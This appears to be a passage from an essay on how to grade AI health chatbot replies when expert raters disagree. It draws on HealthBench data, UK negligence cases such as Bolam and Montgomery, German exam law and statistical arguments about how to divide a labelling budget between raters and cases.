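Even if conciliationists are right, their conclusion is weaker than step 3 of the argument. A and C may not currently know whether the reply was good enough, but they could still find out. Conciliation would also mislead anyone collecting grades, because if raters saw each other's marks first and gave way, the data would show agreement that came only from deference. It is better for raters to grade independently and then record their confidence after seeing the other marks.

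### Tests that could separate the positions

The four positions predict how raters will behave only when combined with assumptions about how raters form their judgements. The table uses the assumptions that seem most natural.

| What raters do | One correct answer | No correct answer, or correct relative to a standard | Replies on a par | Do published data decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same replies again | Often change their marks if their errors are slips, but not if they are biased | Mostly repeat their marks | Waver between replies that are on a par | No |
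| Receive the missing context | Disagree much less | Disagree less, but conflicts between standards remain | Disagree less if the new facts favour one reply | Only that missing context goes with more disagreement |
| Discuss the case | Reach the same answer in separate panels | Keep their own standards, or reach different answers in different panels | Accept that neither reply is better | No |
| Learn how users fared | Move towards the same grades | Agree about the effects but weigh them differently | Still see no winner if the replies help in different ways | No |

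Mackie's and Kölbel's positions share a column because they differ over whether C's grade can be true, and no pattern of ratings would be evidence either way.

HealthBench's physicians and the three psychiatrists graded each reply only once. C's 332 identical marks for boundaries suggest that C would give the same marks again, but such consistency fits three of the four positions. C could be applying a standard that is neither right nor wrong, applying one that is right from C's perspective, or making the same mistake every time.

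All four positions allow missing context to cause disagreement, so the higher rate of disagreement in HealthBench conversations that lack context doesn't favour any of them. Distinguishing between them requires measuring how much disagreement remains once raters have the context. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest asking physicians to flag which combinations of reply and criterion lack information. Developers could then fill those gaps and have new physicians grade the completed cases.

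The psychiatrists discussed practice replies before grading and still disagreed afterwards. Jafari and colleagues warn that longer discussion might only make them conform, but using several panels that never meet would address this worry. Conformity should lead different panels to different answers, depending on who is most persuasive in each. If all the panels reached the same answer, either it would be correct or the whole profession would share a bias.

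Both studies used simulated messages, so nobody knows how real users would have fared. Even with real users, a single outcome would prove little, since someone can have a bad week after receiving a good reply. A developer would need to randomly assign many users to replies with or without AI reminders, then compare how many sought help, stopped writing or came to depend on the chatbot. The results could settle the factual part of the dispute between A and C. Any remaining disagreement would be about which of those users mattered most.

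### Averages of conflicting standards

Developers usually can't wait for philosophers to settle the matter, so they average the grades. Jafari and colleagues object that the average reflects no expert's judgement, but that isn't a problem in itself. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, the average may match nobody's guess and still be closer to the truth than almost all of them. An average of grades deserves the same trust if the raters are all estimating the same thing and their errors are independent and tend to cancel out.

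When raters apply different standards, their average mark depends on who is on the panel. The three psychiatrists' mean mark for boundaries was about 3.2. If a psychiatrist who marked like C had taken B's place, the mean would have been 2.7 for the same replies. Averaging can also mislead when two replies are on a par, because it will nearly always put one slightly ahead of the other, and a developer may treat that gap as a real difference in quality.

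The average isn't much of a compromise between the psychiatrists. C gave the same mark to 332 of the 360 replies, which lowered their averages but left their order entirely to A and B. A model trained to prefer the higher-scoring replies would learn about C's standard only from the other 28.

If experts are not estimating the same quantity, an average of their ratings can still have authority as a fair procedure, as a vote does. But then it matters who gets to vote, and three psychiatrists chosen by researchers don't represent their profession, let alone patients and carers. Jafari and colleagues rightly call averaging a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a chatbot makes and which users are harmed by them.

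One recommendation is to ask experts to state their standards before they start grading, and to label each mark with the standard behind it. The developer of a tool for a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose standards suit people in crisis. Choosing which standards to favor is much harder for the developer of a general chatbot, which often can't tell whether the next user is in danger or just curious about ways to cope with stress.

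## Grading when more than one reply is acceptable

Raters can judge whether a competent professional could defend a reply, which is easier than choosing between experts' standards and makes that choice unnecessary. The replies that pass make up the acceptable range. This works whether the replies are on a par, correct by different standards, or unequal in a way nobody can yet establish. Courts have judged doctors this way since the 1950s, because they have to decide negligence claims in which qualified expert witnesses contradict each other.

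### A responsible body of opinion

In the English case *Bolam* (1957), a psychiatric patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The test from that case, as restated in the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), is whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion, not necessarily a majority, accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that, in rare cases, a court can reject a professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

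Under these two rules, a chatbot's reply passes if a responsible group of professionals would defend it and their reasons hold up. The psychiatrists' dispute over AI reminders would then no longer affect the grades. Psychiatrist A would defend a reply without a reminder and psychiatrist C would defend a reply with one, so both would pass, provided that other professionals share each view.

But negligence law sets a minimum standard. A doctor can be mediocre for a whole career without being negligent, and a test that used only *Bolam* would give an excellent reply and a barely defensible one the same mark.

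### What the person needs to know

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court limited what professional opinion can excuse. Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. In a vaginal birth, diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because she believed that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean section and that a caesarean section would not be in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and Montgomery's son was born with cerebral palsy.

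The Scottish courts applied *Bolam* and rejected the claim because two expert witnesses defended the obstetrician's silence. The Supreme Court reversed their decision. Assessing the risks of a birth takes medical skill, but the patient has a right to decide which risks to run. The court reasoned that applying *Bolam* to what doctors disclose would protect "divergent attitudes among doctors as to the degree of respect owed to their patients".

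A doctor must now take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court said that no percentage can determine whether a risk is material, and that overwhelming a patient with technical detail doesn't fulfil the duty. Doctors may still withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health.

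*McCulloch* settled the boundary between professional opinion and the patient's right to be told about treatment options. A cardiologist saw a 39-year-old man who might have had inflammation around the heart. She didn't suggest an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was no longer in pain and the diagnosis was unclear. He died four days later, and his family argued that she should have told him about the drug. One expert witness would usually have prescribed it even without pain, and another saw no benefit in it. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable, so the cardiologist had not been negligent.

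The UK Supreme Court agreed and explained the law with an example. Suppose there are ten possible treatments and a doctor considers only four reasonable, with the support of a responsible body of opinion. The doctor needn't mention the other six, but must explain all four, not just the one they recommend.

These cases are about doctors, but a rubric for chatbots could make the same division. Professionals would decide which advice is defensible, but a reply couldn't leave out what the user needs to know just because some professionals would have done so. For example, a reply that recommended one reasonable treatment and concealed three others would fail, no matter how many physicians agreed with the recommendation.

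This also complicates the verdict on AI reminders. A reminder gives the user information, so the verdict should depend on whether someone in the user's position would find it significant, and a psychiatrist's own attitude to reminders has little bearing on that. Someone who has just opened ChatGPT already knows they are talking to an AI, but someone who reaches a chatbot through a clinic's website may not.

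### Answer latitude in German exams

German examination law offers a way to reward quality among acceptable replies. It gives candidates an *Antwortspielraum*, or answer latitude. According to Nagl, an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. But the latitude protects only the result, so a defensible solution with a weak argument can earn fewer points than one with a strong argument.

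Courts similarly review in full whether an examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong, but mostly leave the examiner to judge how persuasive the answer was. Raters of chatbots could likewise decide first whether a reply's approach is defensible, then grade how well the model carried it out. A generic list of ways to drink less might pass the first step but score low on the second.

Rubrics are hard to apply when defensible approaches differ in length. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and step B is worth six, but B arises only if the candidate answers A in a certain way. A candidate who defensibly answers A the other way never reaches B and can score at most four points out of ten. If the examiner drops the six points for B, that candidate can earn full marks for a much shorter answer.

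The same would happen if a user asked a chatbot about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets and it replied only by asking which tablets they take. If the rubric gave four points for asking and six for advice, that reply would score either 40% or 100%, and neither seems right. Nagl concludes that examiners need a rule that gives each path a comparable chance to score.

Model graders may have difficulty when more than one reply is acceptable. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic legal grader on defensible alternative solutions. The nearest evidence comes from Thai bar exam essays, where examiners disagreed about the same answer on a point the grading regulation left open. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none matched the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

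### Six physicians against four

Suppose a 58-year-old user has had a burning feeling behind the breastbone after meals for two weeks and asks which antacid to buy. The model replies that this is probably acid reflux, suggests an antacid, advises seeing a doctor within the week, and lists symptoms that require an ambulance. Six of ten physicians pass the reply. The other four fail it because they would want someone that age to be examined the same day.

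With a majority label, the reply passes and gets full credit, exactly as if all ten physicians had approved.

The antacid reply gets 0.6 if credit is proportional to support. Script concordance tests, which some medical schools use to examine clinical reasoning, use a similar method. Candidates judge how a new finding affects a possible diagnosis, and a panel of doctors answers the same questions. The panel's most popular answer gets full credit, and every other answer gets credit in proportion to how many panellists chose it. One could grade model graders this way. A grader that passed the antacid reply would get 1, and one that failed it would get 4/6, or 0.67.

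Under the acceptable range, the reply passes if the six physicians who approved it have a sound reason, and it would also pass if only four had approved it. But it would fail despite its majority if the user had mentioned that the pain also comes on when climbing stairs and the six had overlooked this. That symptom suggests heart disease, so their opinion would not withstand logical analysis.

These rules can rank models differently. Imagine that ten physicians judge 100 replies from each of two models:

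| Physicians who pass the reply | Model A's replies | Model B's replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 80 | 40 |
| 6 of 10 | 0 | 45 |
| 4 of 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 0 |

If four physicians with sound reasons are enough to defend a reply, the scores are:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80 | 85 |
| Proportional credit | 84 | 73 |
| Acceptable range | 90 | 100 |

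Model A wins by 11 points under proportional credit and loses under the other two rules. Every physician accepts most of its replies, but no physician would defend ten of them. Proportional credit deducts ten points for those ten, the same as it would for 25 replies that six in ten physicians accept. The rule should not penalize the two sets equally if the ten replies could kill someone.

Proportional credit also rewards conventional replies. If a guideline has just changed and only three of the ten physicians know about the change, a reply that follows the new guideline gets 0.3. A model trained on such scores would learn to say what most physicians say.

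The main objection to the acceptable range is that it excuses weak conduct. Model B gets full marks even though at least four physicians failed 60 of its replies. Many physicians can also defend a bad practice. The American "cowboy" doctors, who recommended more intensive treatment than guidelines support, were numerous enough to count as a body of opinion. Judges rarely use *Bolitho* because they lack medical training. A panel of physicians has that training and could reject poor reasons much more readily.

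Counting votes is a risky way to find out whether any expert would defend a reply. Suppose physicians give the wrong label by accident 13% of the time, a rate that could by itself explain HealthBench's disagreement. There is then a 75% chance that at least one of ten physicians would pass an indefensible reply, and a 13% chance that three or more would. Physicians who pass a reply that most of their colleagues fail should therefore reread it and give their reasons.

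### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also preserve expert disagreement and train on it, as Jafari and colleagues recommend after finding so much of it among their psychiatrists. The simplest method is to store every label and train the model grader to predict the share of physicians who would pass a reply. Suppose the grader's penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and one random physician's label (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). For the antacid reply, the average penalty is 0.24 if the grader predicts 0.6 and 0.40 if it predicts a certain pass. The average penalty is lowest when the prediction matches the true share. However, a share of 0.6 doesn't distinguish physicians' slips from their settled opinions, and the developer still has to decide what to do with a reply that 60% of physicians would pass.

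Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes that decision explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a new item. The developer specifies what kinds of people should sit on the jury and in what proportions, and the system draws jurors to match and combines their predicted labels. Suppose the six physicians who passed the antacid reply were all GPs and the four who failed it all worked in emergency medicine. A jury of eight GPs and four emergency physicians would probably pass the reply, and one with those numbers switched would probably fail it.

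Choosing the jury is a value choice, and a developer could pick the jury that rates its model most favourably. The usual alternative, a majority vote, is no more neutral, because the result depends on who happened to be on the panel. With jury learning, a developer can at least publish the jury's composition for others to criticise.

HealthBench averages about 327 labels per physician, which may be enough to learn each physician's grading habits. But choosing jurors by specialty may achieve little, since Borgohain and Mariathas detected no effect of grading within one's own field. A jury chosen by professional standard might differ more.

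To tell slips from real disagreements, raters would have to declare their standards before grading. A physician might write, "New chest discomfort after 50 needs an examination the same day." The developer could then check whether the physician's own marks follow this rule, much as German courts check that examiners have applied their own standards equally to every exam script. Marks that break the rule are probably slips, and disagreements between raters who each follow their own rule are probably real. But experts often can't put into words what they respond to, so a physician may break a declared rule for a good reason that the rule left out.

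Finally, developers can refer split cases to more people. In HealthBench, the physicians split on about 6,600 cases. Three more physicians on each would require nearly 20,000 labels, about a third of the number already in the dataset. Such cases are much harder to find without first asking several physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas's best predictor was little better than guessing. They note that other researchers reached an AUC of 0.78 when predicting disagreement about diabetic patients' eye scans, but reading those scans is a much more standardised task. Sending a case to people whenever several model graders disagree may not work either, because the Thai results suggest that model graders can all agree with the majority on a question that divides human examiners.

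### More raters or more cases

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation among the qualities its health tests assess. A single total doesn't show how well physicians agree on each quality. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more often about emergency referrals (25.8% of cases) than about responding under uncertainty (19.2%). Developers should report agreement next to the score for each quality, so readers know which scores to trust.

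They should also report contested and uncontested cases separately. Borgohain and Mariathas use a measure that could help to sort them, the share of pairs of raters who disagree:

disagreement = 2 × passes × fails / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the number of raters. For the antacid reply, this is 48/90, or 0.53. A nine-to-one split gives 0.20.

Two raters are far too few to show whether physicians disagree about a reply. If 60% of all physicians would pass it, two chosen at random will both pass it 36% of the time and both fail it 16% of the time, so a deeply contested reply would look uncontested more than half the time. Ten physicians would all agree less than 1% of the time.

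In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between cases and raters. They fitted a simulation to people's ratings of toxic and offensive posts, then created a nearly perfect model and a slightly worse one. For measures based on the size of a model's errors, adding ratings per case usually made the difference between the models easier to detect than adding cases did. Even with 1,000 cases, the test needed at least 25 ratings per case. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the cases on which each model did better, adding cases helped more.

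Their result may overstate the value of extra human raters. Each simulated model also gave more responses per case as the number of ratings rose, so part of the gain could come from averaging out the models' own randomness. The simulation also used ratings on a scale, whereas HealthBench's criteria are yes-or-no. Members of the same team turned to categorical labels in a 2025 follow-up.

For a model's average score, extra raters per case are a poor use of a fixed number of labels. If V is the variance between cases, W the variance between raters on the same case, N the number of cases and K the number of raters per case, then

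variance of the average = (V + W/K) / N

HealthBench's labels give a variance between cases (V) of about 0.07 and a variance among raters on the same case (W) of about 0.11. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points if one rater grades each of 10,000 cases, and about 0.9 points if ten raters grade each of 1,000 cases.

Developers who want both an accurate average and a picture of where physicians disagree could have one physician label most cases and ten or more label a random subset. When new cases take a lot of expert time to write, it makes more sense to collect more ratings per case. Nagl reports that each item in one Chinese legal test, including its rubric, took about three expert hours to write. Another rating of an existing item would probably take much less.

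### Gaps of a few points

LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 on HealthBench Professional in July 2026, based on OpenAI's launch figures. The lowest of the three models listed scored 55.7. The site warns that OpenAI's score isn't comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's documents, so a gap of a few points between the two companies' models may reflect only differences in scoring.

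Even when the scoring is the same, a gap of 4.8 points can't be compared directly with a disagreement rate of 22.5%, because the rate describes individual judgements and the gap is a difference between averages. Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of cases. If scores on individual cases had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about 3.6 points with 525 cases per model. A gap of 4.8 points would then probably be more than luck, while a gap of two could easily be luck. The full HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, which would reduce the margin to about 1.2 points. On that test, OpenAI scored two of its older models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, at 59.8% and 57.6%, a gap of 2.2 points that is also probably more than luck.

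Differences in standards don't cancel out. Suppose contested criteria carry 22.5% of the points, and two models do equally well on everything else. If one model earns 60% of the contested points and the other earns 40%, their totals differ by 4.5 points. A difference of about 10 percentage points on the contested criteria would be enough to produce a 2.2-point gap, so a lead of that size could come entirely from conduct that many competent physicians would grade the other way.

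Scoring the criteria that physicians agree about separately from those they dispute would show whether a model with a higher overall score behaves better. If the model also leads on the agreed criteria, it is better by nearly every physician's standard. If it doesn't, its conduct is only closer to what the people who wrote the rubric prefer.
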